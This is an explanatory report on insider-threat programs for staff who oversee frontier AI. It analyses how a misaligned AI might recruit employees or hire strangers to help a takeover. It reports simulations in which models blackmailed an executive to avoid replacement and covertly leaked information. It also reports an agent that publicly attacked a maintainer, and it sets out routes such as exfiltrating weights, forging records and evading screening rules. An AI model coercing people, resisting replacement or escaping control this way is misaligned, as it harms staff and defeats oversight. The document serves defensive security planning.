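# Insider-threat programs for staff who oversee or work with frontier AI

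## What an insider-threat program is and which AI staff it would cover

An insider-threat program is a set of measures an organization uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by its own trusted people. The United States government built its programs around spies and leakers with access to state secrets. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, have begun to build their own programs because their staff can access technology that foreign states and rival firms want. Some researchers now think the AI itself could also recruit staff.

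### Four kinds of insider

An insider is a person with authorized access who uses it, knowingly or not, in a way that harms the organization or others. The US government's 2012 *National Insider Threat Policy* also covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's protective-security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. But their insiders also range from deliberate to unwitting, and from self-directed to manipulated or coerced by someone else. For practical purposes, insiders fall into four groups: the deliberate, the coerced, the deceived and the careless.

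Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, was a deliberate insider threat. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew the Chinese government would benefit.

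The nearest example of coercion is a simulation. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the AI company Anthropic's account of tests on 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model controlled an email account at a fictional company where an executive planned to shut it down. Models in these tests sometimes resorted to blackmail. An executive who gave in would be a coerced insider, but the tests measured only the models' behavior, not whether a real person would yield.

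The other two examples come from OpenAI's security training, which Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* described in October 2026. In one training scenario, a friendly parent who asks an employee about work at a playground is a spy, so an employee who answers has been deceived. The company also tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case a spy has recruited someone on the cleaning crew, and an employee who forgets is merely careless.

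*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) raises the possibility that employees become passionate advocates for an AI system while acting entirely in good faith. They would fit none of the four types well, because they act deliberately, under no threat, and may believe that the company is the one doing wrong. The broad definition of an insider still covers them, which is a good reason to prefer it.

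According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders become threats after they join. Ding fits this pattern, since Google hired him in 2019, three years before his first upload. A program that only screens applicants would therefore miss most insiders.

### Where the programs come from

Insider-threat programs grew partly out of the security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists the presidential orders that American agencies rely on. Executive Order 10450 lets them investigate people before and after hiring, and Executive Order 12968 governs access to classified material.

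A clearance settles whether a person may know a secret, but people who handle nuclear weapons must also be fit to do so on any given day. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) is the manual for a scheme that began in the Cold War to check this fitness. Candidates must be US citizens with a clearance, and investigators reinvestigate them every five years, according to President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) describes the rest of the process. A certifying official reviews the candidate's background investigation, personnel file and health records, and holds an interview. Everyone selected takes drug tests, and people in certain nuclear command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations. The official and others must then keep the person under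 "frequent and consistent" observation. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* is similar. It covers people with access to nuclear explosive devices and certain materials, and continuously evaluates them for illness, drinking or drug use that could impair their judgment.

The nuclear schemes are arguably the closer model for AI oversight. Someone who reviews an AI system's actions or can switch off its monitoring is dangerous mainly because of what they might do, and less because of what they might disclose.

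The modern insider-threat program grew out of a leak. SecurityWeek reports that the US Army soldier now known as Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and passed them to WikiLeaks. President Barack Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (2011), printed in the Federal Register. It requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to name a senior official, run a program that detects and prevents insider threats, and report each year on its compliance. The order also set up an interagency task force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence lead together, and gave it a year to issue binding minimum standards. The order forbids the bodies it created to deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

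The standards followed in November 2012. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), a memorandum to the heads of agencies, named the threats as espionage, violent acts and unauthorized disclosure of classified information. The task force's guide counts 26 standards in six categories. Together with the policy they accompany, they require the following:

- A central team under the senior official. It gathers information from counterintelligence, security, computer security, human resources and law enforcement, analyzes it in one place and manages the response. Its sources run from travel records and foreign-contact reports to payroll files and print logs.
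- Monitoring of computer use. Each agency must be able to watch what users do on all its classified networks. Staff sign an agreement acknowledging this, and banners on the network remind them.
- Training, within 30 days of starting work and every year after that. It covers how adversaries recruit insiders, which behavior should raise concern, and how to report it.
- Self-assessment, which the task force supplements with independent assessments.

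By 2024 the task force had assessed more than 97 departments and agencies. These assessments check whether an agency has the required parts in place, but don't measure whether the parts stop anyone. Martin and Mercer write that many practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

Private companies that do classified work must also run insider-threat programs, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks them against minimum requirements, as DCSA's *Insider Threat* explains. These rules don't cover an AI company's ordinary commercial work, but AI companies have borrowed from them. In a 2024 job advertisement for an insider-risk lead, OpenAI listed duties that look much like the government's: combining data from many sources, investigating suspicious activity with the legal and personnel departments, and training staff.

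*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious blueprint, aimed at security that could plausibly thwart the most capable states. It is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft calls for an insider-threat program that brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security, and that can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear.

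Four measures make up much of the daily work of such a program:

- Vetting checks a person's reliability before hiring and, where it is continuous, throughout employment.
- Rotation moves people between posts, or away from one AI system, on a schedule.
- Reporting obliges staff to pass on worrying behavior and suspicious approaches, the latter through a contact report, a record they must file when someone approaches them in a listed way.
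- Access reviews check periodically whether each person still needs each permission they hold.

### Which AI staff a program would cover

The program would cover employees, contractors and outside evaluators who oversee frontier AI systems or work closely with them. Including outsiders follows the government's 2012 policy, which counts consultants and contractors as employees.

Thiergart and colleagues sort every position into five sensitivity levels, based on the person's access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. The top level is for custodians of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model beyond its developer's control. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* similarly lists access to unreleased models, weights, source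 code and evaluation work as sensitive. It points out that testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons or hacking could release controlled information to the tester.

Access is a sensible starting point for deciding whom to cover, but it can understate the risk of some jobs. A person who approves the actions of AI agents may never have access to the model weights, yet a single wrong approval could do great damage. It also helps to consider what each person could do if someone recruited them.

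| Covered staff | What a recruited person could do |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers who train models | Alter training data or goals so that a later model carries a hidden flaw |
| Engineers with access to model weights | Copy the weights out of the company, or run an unrecorded copy inside it |
| People who review AI actions | Approve a harmful action, or mark a suspicious one as harmless |
| Safety testers | Leave out a bad result, or leak the test so that the model can pass it |
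| Security staff | Switch off an alert, delete a log or grant a permission |
| Executives | Order an early release, or overrule the people who object |
| Outside evaluators | Vouch for an unsafe model, or pass on what they learned while testing it |

Security staff deserve special attention because they control the program itself. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which a lead security engineer with a deep personal attachment to an AI takes its weights out of the company to preserve it. The paper argues that this is plausible partly because defenses against insiders make systems cumbersome to work with, so organizations may remain vulnerable to staff with the highest clearance. Executives are exposed because others may try to pressure them. In The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control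 Risks, describes attempts to exploit a company's weaknesses by blackmailing or coercing its executives.

How many people the program would cover depends on how a company is organized. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. (A spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, among other threats.) Where access is that wide, the program would cover most of the engineering staff.

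Job titles are not a reliable guide either. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, and prosecutors accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that the trial is expected in January. If the accusation is true, the harm came from someone whose job does not clearly fit any row of the table.

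### When the recruiter is the AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The most extreme worry is takeover, in which such a system gains lasting control over people and institutions. A persuasion-led takeover would rely mainly on changing what people believe, want or agree to, while a hard-power takeover would rely mainly on force, cyberattack, weapons or the seizure of infrastructure. Neither has happened. In either case, the AI could recruit an employee, which means bringing that person to act for it by reward, threat, argument, attachment or deception. The employee could help a persuasion-led takeover by arguing inside the company for looser controls, or a hard-power takeover by opening a network connection.

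Several writers call the AI itself an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model, like an employee, may use its access to pursue a goal the organization did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues likewise describe misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. The comparison is useful for deciding what a model may access, but it does not settle what to do about the people around the model, who are the subject of a program for covered staff.

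The older programs are designed for a recruiter who is a person outside the organization. Under government rules, staff report foreign contacts and foreign travel. According to Mint, OpenAI trains staff to watch for competitors and state-sponsored agents who may offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce them. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. An outside recruiter has to find an employee and invent a reason to talk.

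A misaligned AI inside the company would have no such trouble. Staff talk to these systems all day for work. The company itself provides the AI and may have given it access to their documents and email. Traditional contact reports are close to useless here, since an employee would have to file one every few minutes.

Current plans have only begun to address how misaligned AI affects insider risk. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, although they expect later versions to include some. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared British guidance on insider risk with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and found a similar gap. The safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring to catch it.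 It did not address the possibility that the AI might influence the company's employees, although the paper notes that people and AI may cause harm together, knowingly or not.

Defenders do have one advantage, because conversations with an internal AI run through the company's own computers and the company can keep a full record of them. Counterintelligence officers rarely have such a record of a spy's meetings with a source.

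## Why a takeover by force may still need human accomplices

People may matter even to an AI that tries to take power through hacking, weapons or seized infrastructure rather than mainly through persuasion, because AI systems run on machines that people own, guard, repair and can switch off. Such an AI might therefore look for accomplices, meaning people whose actions help its plan. Accomplices can be witting or unwitting, depending on whether they know they are helping the plan.

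A takeover by force requires resources that the AI does not start with. It could get some of them alone, but others would be slow or risky to get without a person's help. Employees with authorized access could supply several of these more quietly than anyone else, so a company that makes its staff harder to recruit as accomplices also makes such a takeover harder. This argument for guarding staff is weakest in its claim about employees, because the conclusion fails if the AI can find a good enough substitute for them.

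### What the AI would have to obtain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists factors that decide whether a misaligned AI that seeks power gets it. Carlsmith stresses that even a very capable system is far from certain to succeed. To take over by force, an AI would especially need computing power, money, physical work and protection from shutdown.

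Computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself, run them faster and train new systems. The AI could rent it, buy it or break into machines that already have it. Manufacturing chips is much harder, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Money is probably the easiest of these for an AI to get alone. Carlsmith mentions theft, investment and selling goods and services as ways to get it. Online theft can bring in a lot of money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft.

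How many people an AI would need for physical work, such as installing servers or repairing power lines, depends on how much of the economy is automated. Carlsmith expects that an AI could control an automated factory or electrical grid much more easily than one that depends on human labor. He lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for the AI to get the human help it still needs.

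Protection from shutdown may be the hardest to get, at least at first, when the AI's copies run in buildings whose owners can cut the power. The AI would need servers that nobody recognizes as its own, false records that make its activity look like ordinary work, or so many scattered copies that nobody could delete them all. Carlsmith points out that hiding is harder where companies and governments are watching, and that large projects need equipment people will notice. An AI might get around this by operating behind a shell company or impersonating people.

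| What the takeover needs | What an AI might do alone | What an employee with access could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Rent servers or hack into them | Reserve company machines for a run that nobody else knows about |
| Money | Steal, trade or sell services online | Approve a payment, or open an account in a real name |
| Physical work | Operate machines that are already automated | Connect, move or repair equipment inside a locked building |
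| Protection from shutdown | Hide copies and forge records | Explain away an alarm, or delay the order to switch off |

An AI that was good enough at hacking could do some of the things in the right-hand column. But an employee with permission does not have to break into anything, so the security team may have no intrusion to find.

Suppose a misaligned model is trying to run a copy of itself outside the company that built it. Alone, it has to find a flaw in the company's network, move its weights, which are a very large file, past the company's limits on outgoing data, and rent servers under an identity that passes a check. A mistake at any point could lead the company to discover the attempt and retrain or delete the model. An engineer who is allowed to handle the weights could move the file, and could rent the servers legally. The remaining hard problem for the model would be recruiting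 the engineer without being reported.

According to Carlsmith, an AI with a good grasp of strategy is less likely to make attempts that would probably fail, and may behave well for a long time because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. A reliable accomplice raises the chance of success, and so could make an attempt worthwhile sooner. Guarding staff against recruitment could delay that point, but the benefit would be very hard to measure because nobody would see the attempts it prevented.

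A takeover may not need many accomplices. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one person releasing a capable AI without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. Few staff could do this, so it makes sense for a program to protect them, but it would have to protect every one, because protecting 99 out of 100 could still end in complete failure.

Some support for the argument comes from Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation who started out as a skeptic. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that it would be immensely difficult. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal and gain control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade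 people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and then carry on without people to support it. The team found that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

Causing human extinction would demand much more of an AI than taking control. An AI in control could leave people alive and put them to work, so it may not need to be able to carry on without them. The Existential Risk Observatory argued in a reply to RAND that such an AI could take as long as it liked over the rest of its plan. If so, it would need willing or deceived helpers mostly before it took control, which is also the only time a company's insider-threat program could do anything about them.

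### Could hacking or robots replace people?

An AI that could break into any computer would have much less use for an employee's password. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models mathematically how AI systems might acquire computing power without human help. In the model, a population of N AI agents hacks into machines and uses them to run more agents. If the agents work alone, whether the population grows depends on how capable each one is, not on N.

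Collaboration changes this because a larger group of agents attacking together is more likely to succeed. If N agents succeed with probability p(N), and a success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one, the expected gain per agent is p(N) × κ. This gain rises with N even if no single agent gets better at hacking. Above a critical size, the population can grow unchecked.

The model is a serious challenge to the accomplice argument, because nothing in it requires a person. But it doesn't show what the critical size would be for real systems, or how the population would reach it. Somebody at an AI company might give the agents a large block of computing power, in which case an accomplice could matter a great deal at the start but not afterwards.

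How far hacking can replace people also depends on the defenders. Carlsmith points out that an AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the cybersecurity of its time. If companies close most of the technical routes into their systems, people with legitimate access become a relatively more attractive way in. Network security and personnel security therefore support each other, and a company that invested only in network security might only move the problem to its staff.

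Robots could replace people in the physical part of a takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which an AI hacks humanoid robots in warehouses, factories and homes, and so gains an immediate foothold in the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how soon this could work. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks today's humanoid robots handle objects far less skillfully than people do and break down too often. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable machines. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks the robots' main shortcoming is their software, which is improving quickly. Companies already make at least thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better software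 could make existing bodies useful.

But an AI would not need hundreds of millions of robots to seize a data center or sabotage a power station. Lee's doubts are mostly about running an entire economy by machine, so they are less reassuring about a short, local use of force. Hacking and robots probably reduce the share of ways to take over by force that need an employee's help, but nobody knows by how much.

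### What if people hand over control willingly?

An AI might also gain control without attacking or recruiting anyone. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will give AI systems control of important infrastructure because doing so is profitable. In its example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to choose trades. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows them all. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. The first firm loses business until it copies its rival or closes.

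On this account, each new system quickly becomes too useful to remove. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, according to the essay, the US government considered cutting off the nation's power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country instead voluntarily dimmed its lights for one minute. An AI that ran hospitals and banks would be even harder to switch off, especially if experts disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

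The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by disabling it or hiding what they do. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens.

An insider-threat program can do very little about a passive loss of control, because it involves no secret approach to report and no stolen file. The decisions behind it are legal, and those who make them are mostly executives, customers and governments, so a program that answers to the same executives can hardly stop them. Anyone who expects control to be lost this way should put most of their effort elsewhere, such as into rules on what AI systems may run.

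Still, a handover consists of many smaller decisions, and covered staff make some of them. Someone has to report that a model passed its safety tests, or recommend that it no longer needs a human reviewer. A misaligned AI could try to influence those people while everyone else believed that the company was making an ordinary business choice. Recruitment and willing handover can therefore occur together. Security teams may struggle to detect this, because a recruited employee might write exactly the same recommendation as one who sincerely thinks the AI is ready.

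### Could an AI hire strangers?

An AI that needs human help could get it from outside the company. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI that still depended on human labor could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks, and could also secretly influence leaders or hack infrastructure.

Joshua Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains how such hiring could lead to crime. An AI agent with a payment card and an account on a freelance website can message workers, give them instructions and pay them. It can also split a plan into pieces, as the leader of a bank robbery might, so that no worker sees the whole. One could photograph a building while another delivers a package there. Workers who did not know they were helping with a crime would be unwitting accomplices without criminal intent, and Krook thinks their legal liability would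 probably depend on what they knew.

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, already lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. Many of the tasks are harmless. For example, Semafor mentions that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies ran low.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 task postings publicly visible on the site on February 20, 2026. Of these, 99 came through programmatic channels, which let software post a task without anyone filling in a web page. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, since a person can use the same channels. But some of the activity looked automated. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds.

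The median pay offered was $25 per worker across nearly all the postings, including harmless ones. The researchers excluded two joke postings priced at around a million dollars. Tasks that involved scouting or checking facts in the real world had a median of $10.

Two coders independently looked for postings that raised security concerns and sorted them into six kinds of abuse, including the creation of fraudulent accounts, impersonation and reconnaissance. One posting asked for someone to find a named individual in San Francisco and contact them in person. In another case, an automated system hired people to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software could read it. A system could hire people in the same way to find out who is on duty at a data center, even though the library calls seem harmless.

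Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules that screened for signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords or payment outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, and the researchers judged only one of those harmless. This suggests that a marketplace could catch crude abuse with little effort. But the result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labeling the postings and tested them on the same postings. They acknowledge that a more careful user could get past the rules by rewording a request. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, because the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive postings but the six categories add up to only 35.

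At that point, the marketplace could have given an AI only limited help. Requesters had filled fewer than 1% of the 12,049 places they offered, and only 14 tasks required somebody to be on site. But workers were clearly willing, with a median of 29 applications per posting. They also could not reliably tell who was hiring them, since the site listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

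Strangers could supply much of the physical work and some of the money for a takeover. They could rent a warehouse, receive a shipment of servers or open a bank account. They may not need much skill. Cotra and Lee both take seriously a future in which people wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Cotra suggests that an AI civilization might need only thousands of people if millions of robots did the rest, while Lee thinks it could need millions or more, because mines, forests and telephone lines all need someone nearby.

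Hired strangers, however, cannot approve a model's release, turn off its monitoring or copy its weights. For that, the AI needs a successful hack or someone with access. Hired strangers can therefore replace staff in only some parts of a plan. They could also help to recruit staff by visiting an employee in person, whereas the AI could reach that employee only through a screen.

Strangers can also become insiders. One posting on RentAHuman offered $60 an hour to someone who would pretend to be another person in job interviews and then in daily team meetings. It came through the ordinary web page, so a person rather than an AI may well have written it. But if this worked at an AI company, the hired stranger would have an employee's access. A company can defend against this when it hires, but it doesn't control the rest of the market for odd jobs, which is a matter for the marketplaces and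 the police.

### What if the AI needs nobody?

A far more capable AI might not need human help. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, in which AI systems, together with robots, mines, factories and power plants, could keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median guess is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He emphasizes the obstacle of unwritten practical knowledge, such as the exact settings that keep a chip factory's machines working. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on such knowledge, and that very capable systems could also learn by experiment.

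Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to show why self-sufficiency matters. Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people would produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, and people must receive a share x of all resources to keep working and be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cooperates, it uses the remaining share, 1 − x, at full productivity. If it does without people, it has all the resources but only a fraction θ of the productivity. The AI therefore gains from cooperating only while θ is less than 1 − x. If people need a fifth of the resources, the AI has no reason to keep giving them that share once it can produce 80% of its full output alone.

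People could still have some leverage if they could inflict large losses on the AI when bargaining failed. Mohseni assumes that this leverage will also shrink as AI becomes more capable, because the same loss will be a smaller share of what the AI can produce.

Most of the model treats humanity as a single party, but an AI seeking accomplices deals with individuals. It could offer one engineer a very good deal and everyone else a terrible one. Humanity's shared leverage is therefore weaker if an AI can recruit people one at a time with such offers, which gives a company another reason to protect the people whose help would be most useful to an AI.

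The engineer should be wary of the deal as well. Mohseni draws on the idea from the study of war that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly concludes that a bargain with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI had what it needed to take over. An accomplice who acted for a reward would have little reason to expect to receive it. Security training could explain this to staff, although it wouldn't deter people whom the AI had deceived or who helped it out of affection.

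An AI might need an accomplice to carry out a takeover, and it might need people to keep the power on afterward. The forecasts by Cotra and Lee concern the second need. An AI that is an excellent hacker could stop needing an employee's help many years before robots could run a copper mine, and it could then force or trick the miners into carrying on. So even if Lee is right about robots, an insider-threat program for AI staff might be useful for much less than 50 years.

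This objection limits when the program is worthwhile but doesn't rule it out. The program would help most while AI systems are capable enough to attempt a takeover but would still benefit from an insider's help. Nobody can say how long that period will last, and if it is very short, a program that takes years to build may not be ready in time.

### Does guarding staff cover both routes?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these objections. Let w be the share of takeover risk that comes from persuasion-led routes, so that 1 − w comes from hard-power routes. Let s be the share of persuasion-led routes that pass through staff, and h the share of hard-power routes that do. Finally, let e be the share of recruitments that the program stops. The program then removes this fraction of the total risk:

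reduction in risk = e × [w × s + (1 − w) × h]

Suppose the program stops 30% of recruitments (e = 0.3), and that half of persuasion-led routes (s = 0.5) and 60% of hard-power routes (h = 0.6) pass through staff. For someone who thinks force is the main danger and puts persuasion's share of the risk at 20% (w = 0.2), the program reduces the risk by 0.3 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.174, or about 17%. For someone who worries mainly about persuasion and sets w at 0.8, the reduction is 0.156, or about 16%. Both have almost equally strong reason to support the program, though they disagree sharply about how an AI would take over.

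The agreement disappears if hard-power routes rarely need staff. The table keeps e at 0.3 and s at 0.5, and changes only h.

| Share of hard-power routes that pass through staff (h) | Reduction if force is the main danger (w = 0.2) | Reduction if persuasion is the main danger (w = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.174 | 0.156 |
| 0.3 | 0.102 | 0.138 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured any of them. In this example, whether the program covers both routes depends on h. If h is close to s, the program's value hardly depends on which kind of takeover is more likely. If hacking, robots and hired strangers bring h down to zero, the program is worth four times as much to someone who fears persuasion as to someone who fears force, and the case for it rests almost entirely on persuasion.

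My own reading of the evidence does not belong in a formula this rough, but some of the objections are stronger than others.

Hacking skill lowers h the most because it can replace the permissions that make an employee useful. Hired strangers lower h less because they lack those permissions.

The formula also assumes that stopping a recruitment stops the takeover, which may greatly overstate the program's benefit. Suppose the AI approaches three employees and needs only one of them, and the program has a 0.3 probability of stopping each approach, independently of the others. The probability that it stops all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If force is the main danger and h is 0.6, the reduction in risk falls from 0.174 to about 0.016.

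The result is very different if one failed approach exposes the AI. The chance of catching at least one of the three is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.66. If the company then shut the AI down before another recruit could act, the reduction would be about 0.38. A company's response to the first approach it catches could therefore matter more than whether persuasion or force is the greater danger.

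## How an AI could recruit a member of staff

An AI might recruit an employee through a reward, a threat, a sincere argument, emotional attachment or deception. Someone has to recognize the attempt before the company can respond, and each method would look different to a colleague or to someone reading the logs. Models have attempted blackmail in simulations, and one model used fake identities against real people, but there is no known case of an AI deliberately turning a trained employee against an employer.

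### Five routes

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* sorts manipulation into three types. Incentivization changes what a person stands to gain or lose, so that complying with the AI becomes the rational choice. The paper calls this inducement when the incentive is a reward and coercion when it is a threat. Persuasion changes a person's beliefs or values, by giving reasons or by exploiting emotional, social and cognitive biases. Deception causes a person to believe something false, through a false statement or an omission.

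Intelligence services have long used a simpler list of the motives for spying, MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Money and coercion fit under incentivization. Ideology is close to rational persuasion, since a spy who believes in a cause can usually give reasons for it. Ego belongs mostly with the biases, because flattery works on emotion. MICE omits deception because it lists the motives of people who know they are spying. It also omits affection, although East Germany's "Romeo" agents recruited West German secretaries by seducing them. Both omissions matter more with an AI, since employees rely on it for facts and may talk to it more than to most of their colleagues.

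| Route | Nearest motive in MICE | What a defender might notice | Would it show in the logs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Money | An AI offers something it has no authority to give | Usually, because the AI has to make the offer somehow |
| Threat | Coercion | An AI mentions an employee's private life alongside a request | Usually, unless the AI only hints |
| Sincere argument | Ideology | An employee presses for looser controls, using evidence that came only from the AI | Rarely, because good advice looks the same |
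| Emotional attachment | Ego, in part | An employee hides conversations with an AI, or fights its replacement as if defending a friend | Sometimes, because the language is emotional |
| Deception | None | A claim that nobody can confirm, or several sources that turn out to be one | Very rarely, above all when the AI leaves something out |

The last column follows the expectations in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, which were untested when the paper appeared. A real attempt would probably combine several routes.

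Recruitment by an AI would probably also be gradual. In a 2013 article, Randy Burkett of the CIA argued for replacing MICE with principles from social psychology, such as people's tendency to return favors and to stick to earlier commitments. The paper's list of techniques an AI could use includes many of these principles. They give defenders a reason to review all of an AI's requests to one person together, because each might seem reasonable alone.

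### Reward and threat

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests, without giving data, that frontier companies attract very ambitious people, a few of whom might compromise security for an extreme personal gain. Paying an employee would be awkward for an AI inside a company, since payments leave records. Helping with the employee's career would be a subtler reward, because it would be hard to tell apart from an AI assistant's ordinary work.

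There is much more evidence on threats. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail simulations, the AI had a goal that conflicted with its company's new strategy, and it learned from company email that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

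These rates come from a scenario that Anthropic designed to leave the models few options. The emails implied that honest appeals to Kyle had already failed, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Models that faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals did not misbehave. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Some of this progress may depend on models recognizing the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

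Lynch and colleagues also describe a real attempt at coercion. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It had no access to his employer's email and could pressure him only through public posts.

Someone in Kyle's position has a strong reason to keep quiet, because reporting the threat means revealing the secret. A company therefore shouldn't rely on victims to come forward when the threatening message is already in its own email system.

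### Sincere argument

The closest thing to a recorded recruitment is another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic, while a second AI played the human staff. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company planned to announce that a new model had resisted a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, with 150 examples, even though the same model had failed with 15 in an older test.

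Atlas first used the proper channels, raising the problem with the evaluation lead, then the team lead, and finally the company's leadership. The leadership replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Then the company released the model, the evaluation lead resigned, and the folder with the older test disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

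In its private reasoning, Atlas listed the employees who might still act and described Jenny, a junior researcher, as "scared but possibly willing". Atlas gave her evidence she would not have found alone and kept her up to date on events outside the company. It also warned her she could lose her job and told her she owed it nothing. She eventually asked for help wording an innocent-looking question and posted it where researchers from rival companies would see it.

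By the time Atlas told Jenny that she didn't have to act, it had already supplied both the evidence and a reason to use it. Most of its messages would look harmless to someone reading them one at a time. On a generous reading, Atlas helped a worried colleague raise a legitimate concern. Lynch and colleagues saw real moral conflict in its reasoning, rather than calculated manipulation.

For the same reason, the researchers had no reliable automated way to count this pattern, so nobody knows how common it is. They did count a cruder act, in which the model itself sent confidential information out of the company, and found it in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. Because an AI played Jenny, the simulation cannot show whether a real employee would have cooperated.

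An AI could also argue on its own behalf. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes an AI that persuades employees that its interests matter morally and that respecting them requires fewer restrictions. An employee could be right that the AI's interests matter and still do great harm by loosening its restrictions. A security team can't settle whether an AI has morally important interests, and it would be unwise to treat everyone who takes the question seriously as a suspect. The team can more easily judge what the AI asks for. Discussing AI welfare is harmless, but a request for the model's weights is dangerous however good the argument for it.

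### Emotional attachment

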